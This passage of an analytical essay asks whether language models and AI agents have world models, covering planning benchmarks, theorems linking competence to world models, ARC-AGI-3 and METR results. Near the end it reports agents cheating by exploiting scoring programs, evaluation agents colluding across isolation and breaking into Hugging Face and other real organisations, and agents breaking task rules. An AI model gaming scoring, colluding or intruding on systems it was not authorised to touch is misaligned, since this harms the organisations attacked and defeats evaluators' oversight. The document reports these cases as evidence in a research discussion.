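*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) compared ordinary language models with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The best ordinary model, the largest Llama 3.1, solved 62.6% of the normal puzzles. No ordinary model reached 5% on the renamed ones, which strongly supports the retrieval account of those models. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the normal puzzles and 52.8% of the renamed ones, but only about 24% of larger normal puzzles that needed at least 20 steps.

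A year later, Corrêa and colleagues tested newer reasoning models on harder planning problems in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, an established planning program. Disguising the names in the problems still lowered every model's score, though by less than in earlier studies. Newer versions of these models have since been released.

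The rise from below 5% to above 50% on renamed puzzles is hard to explain as better retrieval, since the new vocabulary is as unhelpful to a reasoning model as to any other. The remaining gap suggests that reasoning models still depend partly on familiar words. They could still have a model of the puzzle, because ordinary names carry useful information, such as that a block underneath another cannot move, and anyone without that information has to keep checking the written rules.

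### Fixed computation per token

LeCun has given two reasons why the design of language models prevents them from reasoning and planning well. One, from a July 2025 conversation transcribed in dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), is that a language model runs through a fixed number of layers for each token, so it does the same amount of work to answer yes or no whether the question is easy or hard. He thinks an intelligent system should be able to think for longer about a harder question and find its answer by searching.

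This is correct about a single token. The fixed amount of computation in one pass limits how far a network can look ahead, although Leela's 15 layers are enough to represent a move two turns away. But a model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering "yes" has done roughly 2,000 times as much computation as one that answers at once, and it can use every intermediate result it has written down. A reasoning model can also reason for longer on harder questions.

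LeCun replies that people do most of this thinking in their heads, by imagining scenarios in an abstract mental model, and need to write only for mathematics or perhaps coding. That is a reason to expect written reasoning to be slow, and to work badly for things that are hard to put into words, such as how to catch a falling cup, but it does not show that a model cannot search in writing.

### Errors that accumulate

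The other argument, which LeCun set out in talks in 2023, concerns errors. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, independently of the other tokens. If nothing can bring the answer back, the chance that $n$ tokens are all correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

An error rate of 0.1% looks small, but over 1,000 tokens it leaves a 37% chance of a correct answer.

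| Length of answer | Error rate 0.1% per token | Error rate 0.01% per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.005% | 37% |

The arithmetic is right, so whether the argument holds depends on its assumptions. The first is that errors are independent. They are likely to cluster, because some questions are much harder for a model than others. Suppose a model makes no errors on 90% of questions and has a 1% error rate per token on the rest. Its average error rate is still 0.1%, but about 90% of its 1,000-token answers will be free of errors, compared with 37% if it had a 0.1% error rate on every question.

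The second assumption is that errors are never corrected, and it matters more. Let $r$ be the chance per token that an answer that has gone wrong gets back on track. The chance of being on track after $n$ tokens is then

$$p_n = \frac{r}{r+e} + \frac{e}{r+e}\,(1-r-e)^n$$

If $r$ is zero, this is LeCun's formula. If $e$ is 0.1% and $r$ is 1%, the probability levels off at about 91%, however long the answer becomes. Even a fairly poor ability to notice mistakes stops the exponential decline. Reasoning models do correct themselves in writing, and agents now complete tasks over many thousands of tokens, which would almost never happen if the first column of the table described them.

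Errors in LeCun's proposed system also grow with the length of the plan, which is a reason for it to observe the world again after the first few actions. A language model agent does something similar when it runs a command and reads the result.

The formula is more accurate when mistakes cannot be corrected. An agent that deletes a file without a backup or buys the wrong product cannot fix the mistake by thinking further. The relevant $n$ is then the number of irreversible actions rather than the number of tokens. With a 1% chance of a mistake on each, an agent would have a 37% chance of completing 100 such actions without one. A model also cannot detect some of its own errors, because it would make the same misjudgement when it checked.

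The accumulation of errors over more steps does not by itself explain o1-preview's low score on long Blocksworld puzzles. If the short puzzles took about eight steps on average and the long ones about thirty, a constant error rate per step that gave 97.8% on the short puzzles would give about 92% on the long ones, but the model got about 24%. Each step must have become harder as the number of blocks grew, perhaps because the model had to keep track of more blocks and consider more alternatives.

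### Does written planning count?

Written planning arguably counts as planning with a world model, because the definition of planning does not specify where the predictions must be made. Bush and colleagues' criteria also allow any method of predicting consequences. Zhang and colleagues trace the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who thought an intelligent creature carries a "small-scale model" of reality in which it tries out actions before taking them. A written list of moves and their predicted results can serve the same purpose, as it does in Hao's system.

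However, a chain of thought may only look like planning. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it had done it. The model described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the one. Inside the network, one path had estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model had then combined the two. The explanation came after the answer, so it could not have helped produce it, but a model might also write out reasoning before giving an answer it has already chosen. The empty forecasts that Zhang and colleagues' agent wrote at first are a similar reason for caution.

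Written planning should count if it meets two testable conditions. The predictions must be reasonably accurate for both the chosen and the rejected options, and the model's choice must depend on them. Researchers can test this dependence by changing a predicted result in the text, for example by writing that a move leaves block A buried, and seeing whether the model picks a different move. This is the same kind of intervention as editing a disc in Othello-GPT, but much easier because the plan is already written out. In Hao's system, the choice depends on the predictions by design. In reasoning models, the dependence has to be tested on each task, because the same model may work through one problem in writing and recall the answer to another.

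A language model that passes this test plans with a world model, but part of that world model exists only in the text it writes while reasoning. If it can't write out its reasoning, it may be unable to plan even if it can still predict the result of any single move.

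## Theorems linking competence to a world model

Probes, edits and behavioural tests examine one network at a time, and the results vary between networks. Some researchers have instead tried to prove that any system that performs well enough must have a world model. If such a proof applied to language models, showing that they perform well enough would settle much of the dispute.

### Good regulators

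"Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" is the best-known claim of this kind, and the title of a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. They worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. A *regulator* in their sense is anything that keeps a system within limits, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature.

Conant and Ashby proved much less than this. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, explain that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its system as predictable as possible must respond to each state of the system with one fixed action. Conant and Ashby interpret this mapping from states to actions as a model. But the action can be the same for every state, so a heater that is always on could count as a model of the room. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem"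 for Embodied Agents*, add that the theorem covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Li and colleagues, whose own criteria for world models draw partly on Conant and Ashby, see little immediate use for the theorem in studying neural networks, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

Control engineers have a more rigorous result, the *internal model principle*. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must, under suitable conditions, contain a working copy of the process that generates them. For example, a device that perfectly cancels a steady hum must contain something that oscillates at the same frequency. The principle does link performance to a model, but it requires perfect performance on a single narrow task.

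Virgo and colleagues replace Conant and Ashby's theorem with one that needs almost no assumptions. They prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as its sensors respond. These beliefs may be trivial, and for the heater that is always on, they might be only that the room is within its limits. Virgo and colleagues accept trivial beliefs because researchers have built many simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model. They also say that the model depends partly on the observer, since two observers could attribute different beliefs to the same machine. Their theorem is therefore compatible with almost any view of language models.

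### Agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind get a stronger result by considering agents that can pursue many goals, unlike a thermostat, which has one. They present it as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that an intelligent machine can simply react to the world, because the world is its own best model.

Two of them, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, had proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. The 2025 theorem is about pursuing new goals in an environment that stays the same, which requires less knowledge. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp and a buzzer at the same moment. To turn on the buzzer, an agent only needs to know that pressing the button works. If someone removes the lamp, the agent also needs to know whether the lamp triggered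 the buzzer.

The environment in the 2025 theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees the full state, and it can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation $\hat{P}$ of these probabilities. This is the state and action part of LeCun's definition, and it is more than a representation of the current state, such as Othello-GPT's board.

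A goal of *depth* $n$ is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals. Each sub-goal requires the agent to reach a certain state or take a certain action, immediately, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The theorem applies to an agent whose chance of success, on every goal of depth up to $n$, is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 40% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must succeed at least 36% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to goals can work out a model with an error of at most

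$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the true probability of the outcome in question. They assume nothing about how the agent works or how anyone trained it, except that it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof gives the agent goals that work like bets. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, and each push opens it with probability 0.3. Its goal is to press either a red or a green button and then push the door ten times. If it pressed red, the door must open at most $k$ times, and if it pressed green, more than $k$ times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so only its choice of button matters.

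| $k$ | Chance of success after red (at most $k$ openings) | Chance of success after green (more than $k$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

A perfect agent presses green when $k$ is 2 or less and red when it is 3 or more. Someone who sees only which button the agent presses can find the value of $k$ where it switches, divide that value by the number of pushes, and get 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole table of probabilities.

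An imperfect agent can give a less precise estimate. With $\delta = 0.1$ the robot still has to switch at 3, because red at $k=2$ would succeed only 62% as often as green, and green at $k=3$ only 54% as often as red. With $\delta = 0.5$ the condition allows both mistakes, so the switch can come at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate can be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. More pushes make the estimate more precise but the goal deeper, since $N$ pushes need a depth of $2N+1$.

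### How accurate the model has to be

The following table gives the largest error the theorem allows for several combinations of values.

| True probability $P$ | Depth $n$ | $\delta$ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.0015 |

The third row shows that even a poor agent must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. If it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but does so on every goal with up to 10,001 sub-goals, its choices reveal a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.02.

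In the fourth row, the error can be larger than the probability itself, so an agent could treat a 1% chance as zero. The bets in the proof do allow this. A depth of 101 corresponds to 50 trials, and an outcome with a 1% chance never occurs in that many trials about 60% of the time. An agent that treated the outcome as impossible would always bet on the smaller number, which is the right choice at every value of $k$. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited skill or short horizons need to learn only the more common outcomes.

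But an agent that met the condition on every goal, including kinds of goals the proof doesn't use, might need to know more about rare outcomes than the bound requires. For example, if the environment also contained an event with a 50% chance, a goal could offer a choice between the rare outcome happening once (1%) and the 50% event happening eight times in a row (0.4%). An agent that treated the rare outcome as impossible would make the wrong choice and succeed only 39% as often as it could have.

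If an agent has only one-step goals, its choices can't be used to estimate the probability that an action leads to a particular state. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that always picks the best action for reaching a given set of states at the next step. It needs to know only which action is best. If one door leads to the kitchen more often than another, the agent will choose it whether the chances are 90% and 10% or 51% and 50%. The chances could even be equal, since either door would then be a best choice. Each probability could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, and no procedure can narrow that range from the agent's choices.

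### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each length. They then recovered a model from each agent's choices, using a simpler procedure than the one in the proof. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Training steps | Goals of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
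|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models when an agent did well on average, which suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary. Deeper goals soon stopped improving the models, probably because the agents' knowledge was limited: even 10,000 random steps include only about 100 tries of each action in each state.

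The experiment is weak evidence about systems like language models, because the researchers built a model into every agent. Each agent estimated the probabilities from its training records and used the estimates to plan. The results show that the procedure can recover a model known to exist, but not that an agent trained without a built-in model would acquire one.

### Random choices and hidden states

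*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions. The first is that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. An agent that chooses at random could hedge by pressing red 60% of the time and green 40%. Cifuentes shows that its choices still reveal the probabilities, though less precisely, if $\delta$ is below one half. With $P = 0.5$, 50 trials and $\delta = 0.1$, the largest error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12. When $\delta$ reaches one half, the proof fails because an agent that tossed a coin for every bet would meet the condition without knowing anything.

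The other assumption is that the agent sees the full state of its environment. Cifuentes proves that the result holds even if the agent sees only part of it, or if every state looks the same. After the first button press, even an agent that can't tell where it is can satisfy these goals as well as possible by moving at random, because it will eventually reach the door and push it often enough. It needs to know the odds for the door, but it doesn't need to know how to find the door or notice when it has succeeded.

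Cifuentes points out that the result might not hold for more realistic goals. If the goals were defined in terms of what the agent can observe, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. A time penalty might also invalidate the proof, since wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. In the original proof, a bet on 50 trials, written out in full, lists every possible order of successes and failures, more than $10^{15}$ of them. Cifuentes's proof needs only choices between two sequences, such as one success and several failures in a row. If a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row, it must be acting on a probability of success between 0.28 and 0.32. The theorem is therefore more relevant to real agents, which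 could meet its condition on a much smaller and simpler set of goals.

### Agents that are good at some things

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that the theorem requires the same standard of competence on every goal. They prove that, if goals can be arbitrarily deep, no imperfect agent of a certain type can meet any such standard. Small shortfalls compound when an agent has to repeat a step, much as errors do in LeCun's argument about long answers.

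This does not refute Richens and colleagues, who require competence only up to a fixed depth. The proof also covers only agents that choose actions based on the current state and the goal, without using their history, whereas a language model agent reads a record of what it has done. But Lu and colleagues are right that real competence is uneven. For example, the Manhattan network trained on shortest routes failed after a few forced detours, and the theorem does not apply to it.

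Lu and colleagues therefore ask which individual probabilities an agent must have right, given that it does well on goals that depend on them. For an agent that passes their test on a particular outcome, they derive the bound

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

With $P = 0.5$, $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the largest error is 0.037, half what the earlier theorem allows. But the second term doesn't shrink as goals get deeper, so at $n = 1{,}000$ the earlier bound is tighter (0.024 against 0.032).

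The researchers tried the method in a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door in places where the agent had passed the test, it fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly ideal route. When they put a pen and paper in places where it had failed, it often got stuck in loops. As in the earlier experiment, the agents planned with models that the researchers had built in.

The test is seriously limited in practice because it compares the agent's implied probability with the true one. It can check the accuracy of the agent's model only where the tester already knows the true probability or has a good estimate of it.

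Lu and colleagues also prove that a failing agent's behaviour does not reliably show what it has learned, because one can construct a false model under which that behaviour looks competent. Suppose an agent always avoids a sound bridge. It may be acting on a model in which the bridge is likely to collapse, or it may have an accurate model and plan badly. Richens and colleagues show that their procedure recovers the model an agent acts on, true or false, assuming the agent has such a model and follows it closely. Whether language models have such a model is disputed.

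### What "encoded in the policy" means

Richens and colleagues say that an agent's world model is encoded in its *policy*, the rule that assigns an action to every history and goal, so someone can calculate the model from the agent's choices. They state that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else.

An agent could in principle meet the condition with an enormous table listing the right first move for every bet. The procedure would recover accurate probabilities from this agent too, although no part of the agent represents the chance that a door will open. The table of tic-tac-toe boards has the same problem, since it gives every right answer but contains no model of the game.

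A real network could not store such a table, because the number of goals grows too quickly with depth. It would need a more compact method, and for the bets in the proof, the obvious one is to store the probability and compare it with $k$. This is a good reason to expect a competent network to represent the probabilities in some form. But this efficiency argument goes beyond the theorem, and a large set of local rules like those in Othello-GPT might also be compact enough.

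Richens and colleagues argue that their result supports the search for world models inside networks, because a network's activations determine its choices, and a model encoded in the choices must therefore be encoded in the activations. This is correct, but it does not imply that a probe could find the model. Li and colleagues require the function that reads a model out of the activations to be simple. The procedure in the proof runs the whole network on one goal after another and infers the probabilities from the results, so the later layers may do much of the computation that turns activations into a usable answer. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the network has a decodable state. It also doesn't establish that the network uses such a state, since the proof involves no edits to the activations.

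Methods that rely on an agent's choices can also miss knowledge that a probe would find, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. An agent may have an accurate model and still choose badly. For example, the chess network Leela sometimes found the right move in an earlier layer but then played a safer one.

### Language models and the theorem's condition

Nobody has shown that a language model meets the theorem's condition. The experiments in these papers all use small planning agents in artificial environments. To test a language model, researchers would have to give it bets of this kind in an environment with known probabilities and compare its success with the best possible.

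An agent could also be very competent by ordinary standards and fail the condition, which can require choices that few skilled people could get right without a calculator. For example, if a door opens on 30% of pushes, the chance of at most 14 openings in 50 pushes is about 45%, so an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ would have to bet on more than 14.

Some of the theorem's assumptions are also false in the environments where language models work. An agent that deletes a file with no backup can't return to the earlier state, but the theorem assumes that it can get from any state to any other. Transition probabilities can also change, for instance when someone updates the software the agent is using, but the theorem assumes that they are fixed. Richens and colleagues suggest that agents in more realistic environments probably face even stricter limits, but they have not proved this.

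The theorem is most useful in its contrapositive form, that an agent whose choices do not encode an accurate model cannot be competent on all goals of that depth. Suppose the true probability of an outcome is 0.5 but an agent acts as if it were 0.7. By the formula, there is some goal with at most 101 sub-goals on which the agent succeeds no more than about an eighth as often as it could. The failure can be much worse. For example, if the agent had to bet on whether the outcome would occur more than 34 times in 50 trials, it would bet yes and win only about 0.3% of the time.

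The theorem supports LeCun's view that agents must predict the results of their actions to be good at a wide range of long tasks. But it gives no reason to think that engineers must build the predictor as a separate component, because it holds for any agent with the required competence, including one trained without a model. If LeCun is right that almost no agents based on language models can predict outcomes, those agents should fail on many multi-step goals, at least in environments like those in the theorem, and this can be checked by observation.

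## Agents in unfamiliar environments and real systems

An agent's success on a long or unfamiliar task is indirect evidence of a world model. When most sequences of actions fail and nobody has told the agent which ones work, its success is hard to explain unless something in the system predicts what its actions will do. But the agent may get feedback so often that it needs little prediction, or its training may have included similar tasks. Even when something in the system does predict, success doesn't show whether the predictions come from the network, the notes it writes or a program it runs.

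### Games without instructions

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 uses 135 small computer games to test whether an agent can learn how a new environment works. At each turn the agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and responds with one action, such as pressing one of up to five keys, selecting a cell or, in some games, undoing its last move. The prompt tells the agent only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the designers left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures, and kept a game only if at least two of ten people finished it on their first attempt. They also ruled out any level after the first that a million random moves would solve.

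The score for a level depends on how many actions the agent uses:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the agent's number of actions and $h$ is the number a typical successful person needed. Reasoning of any length does not count as an action, so an agent can score higher by predicting the result of a move before making it. Suppose a person finishes a level in ten moves, with five keys to choose from each time. Suppose also that an agent predicts nothing, but can see at once whether a move helped and undo it if not. It would try three keys per step on average and undo two of them, so it would use 50 actions and score 4%. Real levels are harder for such an agent because the value of a move often becomes clear only later.

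When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the record then rose to 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% with Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines earlier attempts at these games by two models that had scored below half a percent. Staff went through 160 replays, using AI tools to search the models' written reasoning and checking the findings by hand. Most often, a model learned what an action did but not how to use it. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed by its sixth move that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target picture. So it knew the effects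 of single actions, which is part of an action-conditioned model, but couldn't plan with them.

In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while falsely believing that a click teleported its character. It kept acting on this belief in the second level, which could not be solved that way, and never recovered. Winning one level is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood the rules. Finishing a whole game is much better evidence, because later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

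Astra's notes were far more precise. It used a kind of shorthand it had invented to record where objects were, what each control did, and which changes to make in which order. One note gave Astra's position and the direction it was facing, and recorded that it was carrying nothing. These notes contain a state, rules for changing it and a plan, and anyone can read them without a probe.

### Where the model of a game is kept

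A language model's weights don't change while it plays a new game, so anything it has learned about the game must be in the text or other stored state it receives on the next turn. The program that assembles this input and carries out the model's actions is called a *harness*.

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses the earlier part of the conversation when it gets too long, a process OpenAI calls *compaction*. The table shows the scores at each reasoning setting.

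| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns come from the same network, so the gap must come from the information the network has when it chooses a move. More reasoning generally helps Astra in the Standard harness, where it has to work out again whatever its notes leave out, but makes almost no difference with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. With reasoning turned off, there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, so much of the gain probably comes from a better record of the game so far.

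*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to interpret the game afresh on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed old messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its explanation fits ARC Prize's later results with Astra.

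The network's model of a particular game is therefore largely outside its weights, in a record it makes as it plays. The harness does not supply this model. The adapter contains no game rules or planning program, and it mostly preserves what the network itself has observed and produced. The network can turn a series of coloured grids into rules and use those rules to choose moves, but it loses much of the benefit without somewhere to keep the results. People also remember what they have worked out in a game, so testing with the adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with people.

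Other harnesses do supply part of the model. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built using a few of the public games. In a different game it scored 0% either way. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general features that every customer can use but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In another setup, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game it wrote one program to find routes, another to predict the movements of patrols, and a third to check its predictions against what happened. Part of its model of the game was therefore an ordinary simulator, and a search program could compare the alternatives.

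The highest score is the hardest to interpret because ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves. It can read Astra's notes in the Standard harness and Astra's code in PRO-LONG to check whether they describe the game correctly.

### Long tasks

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on computer work rather than games. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task an agent is likely to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was about 110 minutes for o3 in early 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated it at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview.

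METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. The figure for Mythos Preview therefore shows that the model did well on nearly all of those tasks, but gives little evidence of whether it could have completed much longer ones. METR had added no newer model to this chart by early September.

A time horizon also measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check the results. METR says they are cleaner than real work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. An employee doing the same job would also know the job's history, which METR's contractors and the agents do not.

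An agent can sometimes cheat by exploiting the scoring program to get a high score without doing the task. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Cheating may still require the agent to predict how the scoring program will respond to its actions, but counting these runs would misrepresent what the agent understands about the task.

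In these results, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and succeeded only sometimes on the rest. LeCun's formula for accumulating errors would give mixed results on most of these tasks. GPT-5's errors instead depended heavily on the task, as one would expect from a model that is right about some parts of a domain and wrong about others.

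Agents score much lower on tests closer to office work. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx in November 2026, a test of long tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed 9.6%, and no model completed any of the legal tasks. In the finance tasks, an agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files. Safety filters lowered the scores of both Opus 5.5 and Astra, and the tasks demand much besides prediction, so the result is weak evidence that these agents lack world models. But it does show that a near-perfect score in small games with fixed rules implies little about how agents will do in less orderly settings, as ARC Prize also acknowledges.

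### Intrusions into real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The same month, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems.

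These agents had not been authorised to act on the systems they entered. An intrusion requires steps that are useful only because of what they make possible later. METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked. If so, they expected to learn something about the scoring by getting in, which is a prediction about the result of an action.

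It is harder to tell how much foresight each agent needed. An agent usually sees the result of a command at once and can often try another if it fails. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of finding a way in, the chance of at least one succeeding would be above 99.9%. The agents also shared what they found, so most may only have followed a route that others had discovered.

The published findings contain even less evidence about whether the agents foresaw the wider effects, such as harm to the company or the investigation that followed. An agent in a misconfigured evaluation may have mistaken a real organisation for a simulated target. It could then have predicted each technical step correctly while its model of the situation was badly wrong. In the cybersecurity part of GDPx, models broke at least one rule of the task in 196 of 200 trials, but an agent that breaks a rule may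 have foreseen the consequences and gone ahead.

### Feedback in place of foresight

Brooks's objection, that the world is its own best model, applies to most of this evidence. A robot that follows a wall needs no map if it can sense the wall and turn whenever it drifts away. Similarly, an agent fixing a program can work in LeCun's reactive mode with frequent corrections, by running the program, reading the error message, changing a line and running it again. The computer stores the state, so the agent may need only a good response to each kind of error.

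The objection is weaker against Astra's results. In the Provider Adapter with maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. An agent that relied mainly on trial and error could not have done this, and ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved the games. The comparison may overstate Astra's efficiency somewhat, because ARC Prize paid its human testers by the session and the completed game, which gave them little reason to save moves. METR similarly observes that agents finish software tasks several times faster than people, partly because they can often write code in one go where a person would write and test it in stages. They may manage this by predicting what the code will do, but they may also have seen similar code before.

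Feedback also does not show an agent what to try next. An enormous number of commands can be typed at a command line, and almost none would help with a given task. An agent that makes progress must have some way to pick out the few that might. It might predict their results or follow habits learned from people who made such predictions.

### Training on similar tasks

An agent could also do well because the environment is less new to it than the benchmark's designers intended. The ARC Prize Foundation found a sign of this in an earlier version of its benchmark, which represents colours only as numbers. Google's Gemini 3 matched the numbers to the correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt neither listed the colours nor mentioned the benchmark. The Foundation thinks developers may have trained models on very large numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or not.

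For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation therefore made the private games different from the public ones. This was necessary because a program that models nothing, like the table of tic-tac-toe boards, can do well on the public games. The Foundation released one that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying moves that people made.

Private games do not remove the problem, because a developer can still train a model on games of the same general type. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 was Anthropic's first leading model developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. It improved on its predecessor by far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have recognised them from the opening position or from its training. In a game that combined rules in a less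 familiar way, it scored below its predecessor. Ning says these results fit training on genre-specific data, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

Training of this kind would weaken the claim that an agent can learn a new environment, but not the claim that it predicts the results of its actions. An agent that recognises a type of puzzle and applies the right rules still has a model of it, which it learned earlier. Varied practice may also teach a model to use what it observes. Matsutani and colleagues improved models' use of a hidden grid by showing them examples from other grids. They found that examples from different worlds also helped on the two earlier ARC benchmarks and on tasks for web agents. The earlier failures show that mistaken recognition can mislead a model. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout and tested moves that made sense only in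 Breakout.

### Withholding feedback

An experiment could separate foresight from correction by feedback. An agent would first learn a game's rules by playing the opening levels. On a later level, it would see the starting position and have to write out every action before any of them took effect. PlanBench already has models write a whole plan before a program checks it. The bets in the proof by Richens and colleagues are similar, since the robot has to press a button before it knows how often the door will open. ARC-AGI-3's own test, by contrast, returns a new picture after every action.

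Agents that perform fairly similarly in the ordinary test could differ much more when they must commit to every move in advance. Suppose a level takes 30 correct moves, and an agent chooses each one correctly with a probability of 95%. If it notices and undoes every mistake immediately, it will need about 33 actions and score roughly 82%. If it has to commit to all 30 moves in advance, it will finish the level only 21% of the time. An agent that chooses correctly 99% of the time would score about 96% in the first case and finish 74% of the time in the second.

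A second version would keep the feedback but make actions irreversible, by removing Undo and ending the game at the first move that makes winning impossible. This would test whether the agent can anticipate a trap, and it would be closer to deleting a file or making a purchase. An agent might pass by predicting accurately only a few moves ahead, whereas writing the whole solution in advance requires accurate predictions throughout.

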